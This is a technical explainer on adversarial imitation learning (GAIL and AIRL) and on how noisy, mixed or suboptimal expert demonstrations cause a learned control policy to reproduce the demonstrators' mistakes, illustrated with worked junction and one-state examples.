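# How adversarial imitation learning fails when expert demonstrations are noisy or suboptimal

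## How adversarial imitation learning works when the demonstrations are good

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a controller to copy recordings of a person or an existing controller performing a task. Training continues until a second neural network, the discriminator, can no longer distinguish the new controller's behaviour from the recordings. The recordings replace the numerical reward that reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a controller by trial and error, needs for each step. Researchers use these methods when that reward is hard to define, as it is for driving a car or handling a fragile object.

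Ho and Ermon introduced the approach in 2016 in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which presented the algorithm now known as GAIL. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) had trained an image generator against a classifier that detected fake images, and GAIL applied this idea to sequences of decisions. Most later adversarial methods build on GAIL.

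If GAIL succeeds, the new controller behaves like the demonstrations. That is desirable when the demonstrations are good, but real recordings contain slips, beginners' attempts and faulty sensor readings. This section explains how GAIL works with clean data, because the effects of flawed data are hard to follow without that background.

### Policies and occupancy measures

At each time step the environment is in some state s (for a walking robot, its joint angles and velocities). The learner picks an action a (the torques on the joints), and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy, π(a|s), is the rule for picking: it gives each action a probability in each state. The task also has a reward r(s, a), and a policy's return is the total reward it collects, with each step's reward shrunk by a further factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

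J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

In imitation learning, the learner has no access to this reward. It has demonstrations, which are recorded state-action pairs x = (s, a), and it can run policies in the environment.

Comparing a policy with a pile of recorded pairs requires putting both in the same form. The occupancy measure does this. It is the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy produces, with the same discounting as the return:

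p_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the probabilities sum to one. For a policy with parameters θ, the usual notation is p_θ.

A policy's return J(π) equals the average of r(x) under p_π, divided by (1 − γ), so it depends on the policy only through that distribution. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every possible reward, including the hidden one. This is why imitation can lead to good performance, since a learner that reproduces a good expert's distribution of pairs earns the expert's return without knowing the reward.

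An occupancy measure also determines its policy. Dividing the measure by its sum over actions in each state recovers the policy, π(a|s) = p_π(s, a) / Σ_a′ p_π(s, a′). Ho and Ermon build on an earlier theorem that no two policies share an occupancy measure, apart from inconsequential differences in states the policies never visit. Matching the expert's distribution is therefore equivalent to recovering the expert's policy.

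Not every distribution over pairs is some policy's occupancy measure. The time a policy spends in a state has to equal the time that flows into it, from the starting distribution p_0 and from other states through the environment's transition probabilities P:

Σ_a p(s, a) = (1 − γ) p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′, a′) p(s′, a′)

A distribution that satisfies this for all states is reachable, meaning that some policy produces it. The constraints are linear, so a weighted average of two reachable distributions is also reachable. An expert who acts in the learner's own environment automatically produces a reachable distribution, which is an advantage of clean data.

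### The objective and the ideal discriminator

Let p be the distribution behind the demonstrations. With good data it is the expert's occupancy measure, though in general it may be a mixture of expert and weaker behaviour. The discriminator D takes a pair x and outputs the probability that x came from the demonstrations and not from the policy, so D near 1 means "demonstration" and D near 0 means "policy". (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels; their D is 1 − D here.) GAIL's objective is

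min over θ, max over D of V = E_{x∼p}[log D(x)] + E_{x∼p_θ}[log(1 − D(x))]

The discriminator raises V by labelling pairs correctly, and the policy lowers V by producing pairs that the discriminator mislabels. Ho and Ermon added a term that favours randomness in the policy, but they used it on only one of their test tasks.

Suppose the policy stays fixed for a moment. At a single pair x, a discriminator output of y contributes p(x) log y + p_θ(x) log(1 − y) to the objective. The derivative with respect to y is p(x)/y − p_θ(x)/(1 − y), and it is zero at

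D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + p_θ(x))

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for generated data in general, not just images. If a state-action pair is three times as common in the demonstrations as in the policy's behaviour, D* = 3/4.

Putting D* back into the objective shows what the policy is minimising:

max over D of V = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, p_θ)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of p and p_θ from their midpoint m = (p + p_θ)/2, where each Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average log ratio of the distribution to m. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero only when p and p_θ are identical, and it reaches its maximum of log 2 when they share no pairs. V at the ideal discriminator therefore ranges from −log 4, about −1.386, to 0.

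The value is lowest when p_θ = p. Every pair is then exactly as common in the policy's behaviour as in the data, so D* is 1/2 everywhere and no classifier can do better than chance. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere indicates success only if it is a good discriminator, because a weak network can also output 1/2 even when the policy doesn't match the data.

### The reward

With D fixed, only the second expectation in V depends on the policy. Lowering it means raising the average of −log(1 − D(x)) over the pairs that the policy produces. This average over p_θ is proportional to the expected return with −log(1 − D(x)) as the reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning can raise it. Holding D fixed does no harm for a small policy step because D* maximizes V, and small changes in D near a maximum leave V almost unchanged.

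At the ideal discriminator, 1 − D* equals p_θ/(p + p_θ), and the reward becomes

−log(1 − D*(x)) = log(1 + p(x)/p_θ(x))

The reward depends only on the density ratio p/p_θ, which is how common a pair is in the data relative to the policy's current behaviour. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into two parts. The discriminator estimates the ratio, and a formula that varies between methods converts it into a reward.

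In a toy example of adversarial imitation learning, the only state is a junction where the demonstrator turned left 80% of the time and right 20%. The occupancy measure is then just those two action probabilities.

| Policy's share of left turns | D* for left | D* for right | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.61 |
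| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A policy that turns left half the time gets more reward for left turns, so it shifts towards them. One that has overshot to 95% gets more reward for right turns and shifts back. At 80%, both turns get a reward of log 2, about 0.69, so changing the mix of turns would not increase the reward. A policy that fully maximised the reward in the first row would always turn left, and one that fully maximised the reward in the second row would always turn right. Training settles at 80% only because each policy update is small and the discriminator adapts to it.

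### One round of training

In practice, p and p_θ are known only through samples. Each round of GAIL starts by running the current policy in the environment and storing the pairs it visits. These pairs are the samples from p_θ, and the demonstrations are the samples from p.

The discriminator then receives a batch of demonstration pairs labeled 1 and a batch of policy pairs labeled 0. As in ordinary binary classification, a gradient step raises log D on the first batch and log(1 − D) on the second. The theory above assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum every round, but GAIL takes only one step. Goodfellow and colleagues, who faced the same choice, explain that training the discriminator to completion would take too much computation and would overfit a finite data set. They argue that it stays near its optimum anyway as long as the generator (here, the policy) changes slowly.

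The updated discriminator then scores every pair the policy has just visited, and those scores are the rewards for a reinforcement-learning step. This step credits each action with its own reward and the rewards that follow it, so an action that looks ordinary but leads to states the expert never visited gets a low total and becomes less likely. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update to keep noisy estimates from changing it too much. Chirra and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later algorithm that serves a similar purpose by clipping the update. The next round collects new behaviour from the updated policy and updates the discriminator again, which changes all the rewards.

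Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generated distribution converges to the data distribution if both models have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at each step and the generator's updates are small enough. They acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't apply in practice, because the proof assumes updates to the distribution itself, while real training updates the weights of a neural network. The theorem is therefore best read as describing the goal of training.

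With good demonstrations, adversarial imitation learning often matches or approaches the expert's performance. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. They first trained expert policies on each task's true reward, then gave the learner a limited number of short recordings from those experts, each containing about 50 state-action pairs. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7 on the harder tasks, regardless of how many recordings it received. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert with every data set size tested.

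They mainly compared GAIL with behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded state and never runs the policy in the environment. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), explains that small errors carry a cloned policy into states the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger ones. On the humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of expert performance, but on Reacher, a simple arm-reaching task, it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL did. GAIL generally needed few demonstrations, but it needed about as much practice in the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward.

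### Why the reward is not the task's reward

The discriminator's score gives a direction of improvement only for the current policy, so Ho and Ermon's term for the discriminator, a "local cost function", is about right. The score is not a learned estimate of how good an action is. At the junction, the reward for a right turn went from 0.34 to 1.61 and then to 0.69 because the policy changed, while the road, the task and the demonstrations stayed the same. The true reward appears nowhere in the calculation, so the numbers in the table would be identical even if left were always the better turn.

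Once the policy matches the data at the end of training, every state-action pair earns a reward of log 2, so training a new policy from scratch on that reward would not favor any action over another. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as their reason for calling GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes that the optimal discriminator encodes a ratio of two occupancy measures, and that the true reward cannot be recovered from this ratio without further assumptions.

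Later methods change the distance between distributions or the reward. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. AIRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(p/p_θ) when the discriminator is ideal. That reward is negative wherever the policy visits a pair more often than the demonstrator did, while GAIL's reward is never negative. The sign of the reward can affect performance independently of how good the imitation is. Chirra and colleagues found that AIRL did poorly on a set of small video games, and they suspect that the agents learned to end the game early because their rewards were mostly negative.

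AIRL is designed to recover the task's reward, so its discriminator includes the policy's own action probabilities. Fu and colleagues prove that it can recover this reward, up to an additive constant, if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the demonstrations come from an optimal policy.

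## Kinds of imperfect demonstration and what they leave undetermined

So far we have assumed that the demonstrations come from one good policy, but recordings of people rarely do. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns basketball from videos of professional games, in which players turn the ball over 14.3 times per game.

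Researchers use different terms for such data. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) uses "noisy" for a mixture of expert and non-expert behaviour. In *DIDA*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024) prefer "imperfect" for such a mixture and reserve "noisy" for good behaviour with a corrupted record. The two problems need different remedies, so it helps to classify demonstrations by their defect and ignore the label.

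Take the junction again, where the recordings show 80% left turns and 20% right turns. Several histories could have produced those numbers:

| What happened | Best policy for the learner |
|---|---|
| Both roads are equally good, and an optimal driver varies between them | Any mix of turns |
| An expert who always turns left supplied 80% of the data, and a novice who always turns right supplied 20% | Always left |
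| One driver turns left 80% of the time, although right is always better | Always right |
| Two drivers supplied equal amounts; the better one turns left 95% of the time and the other 65% | Always left |
| A driver always means to turn left, but 40% of the time picks a turn at random | Always left |
| A driver always turned left, and a faulty logger reversed 20% of the entries | Always left |

The data are identical in every row.

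### Mixtures and the confidence score

In a mixture (the second row), some pairs come from an expert policy and the rest from one or more worse policies. If p_E and p_N are the expert and non-expert occupancy measures, the demonstrations follow

p(x) = α p_E(x) + (1 − α) p_N(x)

The expert share, α, is the fraction of pairs that the expert supplied. If there are several weaker policies, p_N is their average, weighted by how much data each contributed. Tangkaratt and colleagues define "non-expert" to mean that the average hidden reward is lower under p_N than under p_E. A non-expert can therefore act well in most states.

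Wu and colleagues attach a confidence score to each pair, which is the probability that the pair came from the expert. Bayes' rule gives

c(x) = α p_E(x) / p(x)

Suppose α is 0.8, the expert turns left 90% of the time, and the novice turns left 40% of the time. Left turns again make up 80% of the data (0.72 from the expert and 0.08 from the novice). A left turn has a confidence score of 0.72/0.80 = 0.9, and a right turn has 0.08/0.20 = 0.4. The average score over the data set is 0.8, which is α, so the average score of a random sample also estimates the expert share.

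The score measures how likely a pair is to have come from an expert, which is not quite the same as how good the pair is. An expert's mistake in a state that no novice reaches scores 1, while a good action that experts and novices take equally often scores only α.

### Variation that does no harm

Noise lowers the demonstrator's return, but an expert can also act randomly without losing any. Many tasks have more than one optimal policy, and a policy that alternates between equally good actions is also optimal. Copying that variation does not lower return, and Wu and colleagues consider it an advantage of occupancy matching that it can handle a stochastic expert.

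*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) calls a group's demonstrations "diverse" if its members act differently but equally well, and "diverse-quality" if their skill also differs. Demonstrations contain actions but no returns, so a wide spread of actions doesn't reveal whether the demonstrators differ in skill.

### One weak demonstrator, or several

A consistently suboptimal demonstrator follows a single policy that earns less reward than the environment allows. In the mixture formula, α is 0, and the data contain no better behaviour for comparison. For example, recordings of a driver who always brakes too late are as consistent as those of a good driver.

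With several demonstrators, the data set often includes who recorded what. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, give each demonstrator i a separate expert share:

p_i(x) = α_i p_E(x) + (1 − α_i) p_N(x)

All demonstrators are assumed to mix the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour in unknown proportions, at least two of which must differ. This is a strong simplification, since two beginners usually have different bad habits.

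Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, let skill depend on the state, because one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. Their demonstrator i chooses actions with probability

π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|

Here π* is the optimal policy, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρ_i(s) is demonstrator i's skill in state s. A skill of 1 gives optimal behaviour and a skill of 0 gives uniformly random actions. For continuous actions such as motor torques, lower skill spreads the actions more widely around the optimal one.

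### Executed noise and recording noise

Tangkaratt and colleagues describe executed noise in the *VILD* paper. The demonstrator sees state s and picks an action a from the optimal policy, but may carry out a different action u. The environment then responds to u, and the recording contains (s, u). The demonstrator still follows some policy in the environment, so the resulting distribution is reachable.

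The mixture formula fits this case badly. A slip can take the demonstrator into states that a flawless expert never visits, and the next action there may be an excellent recovery. If p_E describes the flawless expert, it is zero in those states, so the recovery gets a confidence score of 0.

Recording noise corrupts the data after the expert has acted. Huang and colleagues model it as a change to the recorded state, from s to As + B, where A is a matrix and B a vector. They leave actions unchanged because they argue that states have more dimensions and are more exposed to faults. In additive noise, A is the identity matrix and B is Gaussian, as with a jittery sensor. In multiplicative noise, B is zero and A distorts the state. In one version, A only reorders the state's coordinates, as would happen if the sensors were plugged into the wrong sockets.

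The environment never responded to these altered states, so there may be no policy that can reach the recorded distribution. An accurate recording can have the same problem if the demonstrator's body differs from the learner's. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) lists motions that the robot cannot execute, along with mistakes and noise, as defects of real demonstrations.

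### How experiments produce bad demonstrations

Researchers usually make flawed data on purpose, so that they know which state-action pairs are bad. They commonly train a policy on the true reward and save copies during training. The final copy is then used to generate the expert demonstrations, and earlier copies are used to generate the novice ones.

Wu and colleagues took equal numbers of pairs from an optimal policy and two intermediate ones, which makes α about 33%. They used a classifier in place of a human judge to score a random 20% of the pairs. Tangkaratt and colleagues (2020) combined 10,000 pairs from the best of six saved policies with up to 7,500 from the other five, so their expert share was at least 57%. Pan and colleagues simulated six demonstrators with 5,000 pairs each. Expert shares ranged from 10% to 90% in one test and from 5% to 15% in a harder one. On Ant, a simulated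 four-legged robot, their novice policy had a return of about 1,266 and their expert about 6,766.

Experimenters simulate executed noise by adding Gaussian noise to the expert's actions or replacing some actions with random ones. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) used random replacement on the video game BeamRider, with probabilities from 0.01 to 0.5. Experimenters test recording noise by altering the stored states instead.

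How the imperfect demonstrations are produced affects how hard the problem is, because random mistakes are easier to detect than structured ones. Suppose a demonstrator in a state with ten possible actions acts correctly 40% of the time and picks uniformly at random otherwise. The correct action then appears 46% of the time and each other action 6%, so the most common action is the correct one. If the demonstrator instead makes the same mistake the other 60% of the time, the most common action is wrong.

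Tangkaratt and colleagues (2020) saw this difference when they tested VILD, which assumes Gaussian noise around an expert's low-variance actions. VILD performed well on Ant when Gaussian noise had produced the bad pairs. It performed poorly when the bad pairs came from saved policies, even when they made up only about 9% of the data. Tangkaratt and colleagues suspect that a poor policy may output a nearly constant action, which would violate VILD's assumption that low variance indicates an expert.

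Saved policies are therefore the harder simulated test, but they are still easier to handle than demonstrations from a crowd of real people. All six of Pan and colleagues' demonstrators drew on the same novice policy, so the data fit the method's formula by construction.

### The label-swap argument

Suppose a learner has unlimited demonstrations from a mixture and no other information about their quality. The data follow α p_E + (1 − α) p_N, where p_E is the expert's distribution, p_N is the novice's, and α is the expert share. If the labels are swapped, so that p_N is the expert's distribution, p_E is the novice's, and the expert share is 1 − α, the sum is unchanged and the data have the same distribution.

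The second world is legitimate because, if its true reward is −r instead of r, p_N earns more than p_E and the definition of "non-expert" holds. Every confidence score changes from c(x) to 1 − c(x). A method receives the same input in both worlds, so if it picks the right group with probability q in the first, it picks the wrong group with probability q in the second. It therefore cannot do better than chance in both.

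Adversarial methods also interact with the environment, but this doesn't help them tell the two worlds apart, because the transitions are the same in both and the learner never sees the reward. More demonstrations wouldn't help either, because the argument already assumes an unlimited supply.

Pan and colleagues found that this swap happens in practice. Their scoring model could come out inverted, with expert behaviour rated as poor. To fix this, they ask an expert to check a few pairs, then flip all the scores if most are wrong. They used five checks, but one worked about as well.

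A related result applies to a single suboptimal demonstrator, where there are no groups to swap. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who maximises R behaves exactly like someone who minimises −R.

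"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that a perverse explanation of the demonstrations, in which the demonstrator acts against its own preferences, is about as simple as the sensible one, in which it pursues them imperfectly, and that some degenerate explanations are simpler still. Simplicity therefore can't rule out the perverse explanation. An imitation learner doesn't have to infer a reward, but to improve on its demonstrator it needs some idea of what counts as better.

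Even a learner that knows which group is which may not be able to separate them. With α = 0.8, a left-turn rate of 80% fits an expert who always turns left and a novice who never does, but it also fits the 90% expert and 40% novice from earlier. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, prove more generally that a single unlabelled data set doesn't allow an unbiased estimate of a classifier's error, even if the share of each class is known.

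### Breaking the tie on a 40/60 data set

Existing methods avoid the argument's conclusion by adding an assumption or a piece of information. To compare what each addition does, suppose that 40% of the pairs in a data set from the junction come from an expert who always turns left, which is the better turn, and 60% come from a novice who always turns right.

The most common assumption is that most of the demonstrations are good. Tangkaratt and colleagues (2020) require α above 0.5, which rules out the swapped world, where the expert share would be below 0.5. On the 40/60 data, this assumption leads the learner to mistake the novice for the expert, and a larger sample only makes that error look more certain.

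Another assumption is that mistakes are scattered while good behaviour is consistent. Beliaev and colleagues' model makes this assumption by treating poor skill as uniform randomness. It can fit the pooled 40/60 data perfectly with an optimal policy that always turns right and a skill of 0.2, since 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. Other skill values also fit, but in every case the supposed optimal policy prefers right, because the novice errs too consistently for the model to treat the errors as noise.

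Knowing who recorded each pair, and assuming that the demonstrators differ in skill, gives the learner more to work with. Suppose Anna and Ben supplied half the data each, and Anna turned left 70% of the time and Ben 10%. If the learner knows their expert shares, α_1 and α_2, two linear equations give the expert's distribution:

p_E(x) = [(1 − α_2) p_1(x) − (1 − α_1) p_2(x)] / (α_1 − α_2)

Shares of 0.7 and 0.1 give an expert who always turns left, which is correct. The complementary shares, 0.3 and 0.9, fit the demonstrations equally well but give an expert who always turns right. So differences between demonstrators can separate the two behaviours but don't show which one is good.

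*Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (2021), which supplies the theory behind Pan and colleagues' method, assumes that the shares are given. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) requires only knowing which of two data sets has the larger share, provided the two classes are distinct enough. Pan and colleagues similarly assume that some pairs could only have come from an expert and others only from a novice. Under such conditions, knowing that Anna is the better driver is enough to determine the shares.

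The remaining option is to have someone label some of the data, with confidence scores, rankings or a few clean examples. On the 40/60 set, one verified expert turn is enough to tell the expert and the novice apart, because they never make the same turn. If their behaviour overlaps, a single verified turn is weaker evidence. An expert who turns left 90% of the time is only 2.25 times as likely to turn left as a novice who does so 40% of the time.

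*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion for statistical estimation. When half the data or less is good, the bad data can look like good data centred somewhere else, so no single estimate is reliable. An algorithm can often still produce a short list of candidates, at least one of which is accurate. The number of verified points needed to choose among m candidates grows only with log m. The final answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) sets out to address the limited accuracy of earlier algorithms. In the junction example, the list would contain one policy that turns left and one that turns right, and a person who knows the road could pick between them.

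## Why a policy that matches its data copies the data's mistakes

GAIL's objective represents the demonstrations only as a distribution, p. If a novice supplied part of the data, the novice's mistakes are part of p, and a policy that matches p reproduces them. Better training doesn't remove these mistakes, because it only brings the policy closer to p.

### The policy at the end of training

Suppose again that the demonstrations follow the mixture p(x) = α p_E(x) + (1 − α) p_N(x). The Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and p_θ is zero only when the two are equal, so ideal training ends at p_θ = p. If both demonstrators acted in the learner's environment, some policy can match p exactly, because a weighted average of two achievable distributions is also achievable.

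One way to produce p is to choose at random who plays each episode, the expert with probability α and the novice otherwise. This controller has to store the choice until the episode ends, while an ordinary policy depends only on the current state. But Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for every policy with memory there is a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure, so an ordinary policy can also produce p.

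To find the memoryless policy, divide p(s, a) by p(s), its sum over all actions in state s. Since p_E(s, a) = p_E(s) π_E(a|s), and likewise for the novice, the result is

π(a|s) = w(s) π_E(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) π_N(a|s)

w(s) = α p_E(s) / [α p_E(s) + (1 − α) p_N(s)]

The weight w(s) is the fraction of the recorded visits to s that came from the expert. Tangkaratt and colleagues give this blend in their paper on noisy demonstrations, but they print the state-action densities p_E(s, a) and p_N(s, a) in the weights, where the derivation gives p_E(s) and p_N(s). The printed version can't be right, because if the expert always turned left at the junction and the novice always turned right, it would give each turn a probability of 1. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that the learner recovers the expert's policy only if α = 1.

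Because the weight depends on the state, the overall expert share α can poorly predict what the policy does in a particular state. Suppose α is 0.8, and the expert spends 1% of the time on the verge of the road while the novice spends 20% there. On the verge, the expert's weight w is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.04), or one sixth. The policy therefore acts like the novice five times out of six in the place where the expert's recovery behavior matters most. In states that only the expert visits, w is 1 and the policy copies the expert perfectly.

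The blend also differs from a policy that follows the expert with probability α at every step. Pan and colleagues note in a footnote that their mixture describes a pool of samples, and that running a blended policy would generally produce a different distribution. For example, suppose a plank takes ten steps to cross, the expert always crosses it, the novice always falls off at the first step, and α is 0.6. A policy that followed the expert with probability 0.6 at each step would cross about 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). The policy that matches the data crosses 60% of the time, because all the samples past the first step come from the expert.

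### The return of the blend

Return is proportional to the average reward under the occupancy measure, and an average over a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, so the blended policy earns

J = α J_E + (1 − α) J_N

where J_E and J_N are the returns of the expert and the novice. It falls short of the expert by (1 − α)(J_E − J_N). The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this expression, so collecting more data of the same quality leaves the shortfall unchanged.

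On Pan and colleagues' simulated four-legged robot, the expert scores 6,766 and the novice scores 1,266. For these scores, the formula predicts a return of about 4,566 at an expert share of 60% and about 1,816 at 10%. These figures are rough because the formula applies to discounted returns, while benchmark scores are usually undiscounted totals.

Behavioural cloning has the same problem. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) analyses data in which each trajectory comes from the expert with probability η and from a weaker policy otherwise. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that cloning all the data falls short of the expert by at most about (1 − η) times the difference in return between the two policies, plus a term that shrinks as the data set grows. They also construct a task in which the loss is that large. With unlimited data, cloning estimates p(s, a)/p(s),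 which is the policy GAIL would reach, so adversarial training does not cause this failure.

Li and colleagues found a case where the weaker policy's data does no harm. If that policy never visits the expert's states, cloning the combined data approaches the expert's return as the amount of expert data grows. This requires the two policies to start in different states, but the return formula above assumes that they share a starting distribution.

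### A one-state example

Suppose a task has one state and two actions, and the good action makes up 60% of the demonstrations and the bad action 40%. With an ideal discriminator, GAIL's reward for each action is log(1 + p/p_θ), where p is the action's share of the demonstrations and p_θ is the policy's probability of choosing it.

| Policy's share of good actions | Reward for good | Reward for bad | Jensen-Shannon divergence from the data |
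|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.95 | 0.37 | 0.148 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.024 |
| 99% | 0.47 | 3.71 | 0.143 |

As in the junction example, the reward pulls the policy towards the proportions in the data, where 60% of the choices are good. This improves a policy that chooses well only 10% of the time. But if the policy already chooses well 80% of the time, it is better than the demonstrations, and the reward pushes it back towards the mistake until it settles at 60%.

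By GAIL's measure, a policy that always chose the good action would have a divergence of 0.164 from the data, a larger divergence than that of a policy that makes the mistake 90% of the time.

A policy that is flawless at the start of training may not stay flawless, because reinforcement learning usually needs some randomness to explore, and any occasional bad action then earns a large reward. If the policy had exactly zero probability of choosing the bad action, it would never collect that reward and would have no reason to change.

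GAIL's optional entropy term changes the share of good actions the learner converges to. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes GAIL's full objective as the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus λ times the policy's entropy. With two actions, entropy is highest at 50/50, so a positive λ pulls the learner below the 60% share of good actions in the data. If the data contained only 40% good actions, the term would raise the learner's share towards 50%, but only because it favours randomness.

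### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that the policy network can represent the blend, the discriminator is ideal, and the target is reachable. Real training can violate any of these assumptions, which may or may not stop the policy from copying the data's mistakes.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that much of the theory of imitation learning assumes, often unrealistically, that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. To match mixed data, the class has to contain the blend of the demonstrators' policies. A policy that outputs a bell curve over steering angles can copy a driver who always passes a tree on the left, but not a data set in which half the drivers pass on the left and half on the right, since that needs two peaks.

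*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that the best available compromise between two behaviours can be worse than either one. In the paper's simplest test, the expert chooses actions a and b equally often and never chooses c. The learner can use only three policies: always a, always b, or a random policy M that sometimes chooses a or b and otherwise chooses c. GAIL's divergence is lower for M than for the other two policies whenever M chooses c less than half the time. A learner minimising that divergence would therefore pick M even if M chose c 40% of the time, because M also covers both of the expert's actions.

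Limited capacity can also help. If the learner in the 60/40 example could use only deterministic policies, always choosing the good action would give a divergence of 0.164 and always choosing the bad one would give 0.274, so minimizing divergence would select the better policy. If the percentages were reversed, it would select the worse one.

A weaker discriminator can miss some differences between the policy and the data. Ho and Ermon discuss earlier methods that compared the two using combinations of a few hand-chosen features. These methods generally failed to recover expert-like behaviour when the features were too restrictive. For example, if a discriminator receives a car's speed but not its direction, any mix of left and right turns scores the same as long as the speeds match, so training no longer pushes the policy to copy either the novice's turns or the expert's.

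A very powerful discriminator causes a different problem when the data set is finite, because it pushes the policy to match the data exactly. Ho and Ermon note that in a large environment, most of the state-action pairs an expert might produce never appear in the sample, and exact matching would forbid the policy from visiting them. The policy would therefore copy the recorded mistakes and avoid good actions missing from the data.

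**Reachability.** Mixtures and slips leave the target reachable. Recording noise may not, in which case no policy brings the divergence to zero.

### Would a mode-seeking method choose the expert?

Perhaps the learner shouldn't reproduce everything in the data. If the demonstrations contain two distinct behaviours, it could copy only one, which some measures of distance seem to encourage.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence has two directions. The forward direction averages log(p/p_θ) over the demonstrations and becomes infinite if the policy never does something that the data contain. Minimising it encourages "mode-covering", in which the policy spreads over all the peaks, or modes, of the data. The reverse direction averages log(p_θ/p) over the policy's own behaviour. Minimising it encourages "mode-seeking", because it heavily penalises actions that are rare in the data but does not explicitly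 penalise leaving out a mode. Minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence can lead to either behaviour, depending on the task and where training starts.

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that AIRL minimises the reverse KL divergence, so we might expect it to imitate the expert and ignore the novice.

Minimizing the reverse divergence, which is mode-seeking, doesn't stop a sufficiently flexible policy from copying the data's mistakes. This divergence is also zero only when the learner's action distribution p_θ equals the demonstrations' distribution p, so the best solution is still the demonstrated blend of good and bad actions. In the example where 60% of demonstrated actions are good and 40% are bad, AIRL's reward is log(p/p_θ). If the learner takes the good action 80% of the time, the reward is −0.29 for the good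 action and 0.69 for the bad one, so AIRL pushes the learner back toward 60%, as GAIL does. At 60%, both rewards are zero. Mode-seeking matters only when the policy class can't represent the blend, which is the situation Ke and colleagues had in mind when they recommended it.

Even when the learner has to pick one mode, it may pick the wrong one. Ke and colleagues write that the choice depends on initialisation and on the mixture of modes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, object to using AIRL on imperfect data because the mode it finds is arbitrary and is not guaranteed to be the good one.

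Even with perfect optimisation, a mode-seeking learner can copy a mistake when the expert supplied most of the data. In a one-state task, the deterministic policy with the lowest reverse divergence always takes the most common action in the data, which may not be one of the expert's. Suppose the expert provides 60% of the demonstrations and alternates evenly between two equally good actions, while a novice provides the rest and always makes the same mistake. Each good action then makes up 30% of the data and the mistake makes up 40%. The reverse divergence is log(1/0.3), or 1.20, for either good action and log(1/0.4), or 0.92, for the mistake. The learner would choose the mistake because the novice is more consistent.

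Experiments on mode-seeking are good evidence that it works when every mode is acceptable, but they don't test whether it finds the better demonstrator. Ke and colleagues' small tasks had several acceptable modes, such as passing an undesirable central square on either side. The reverse divergence led to a policy that passed on one side, while the Jensen-Shannon and forward divergences led to a policy between the two. In their larger simulated robot tasks, the demonstrations had a single mode, and the researchers had to mix some of the true reward into training to get reliable convergence.

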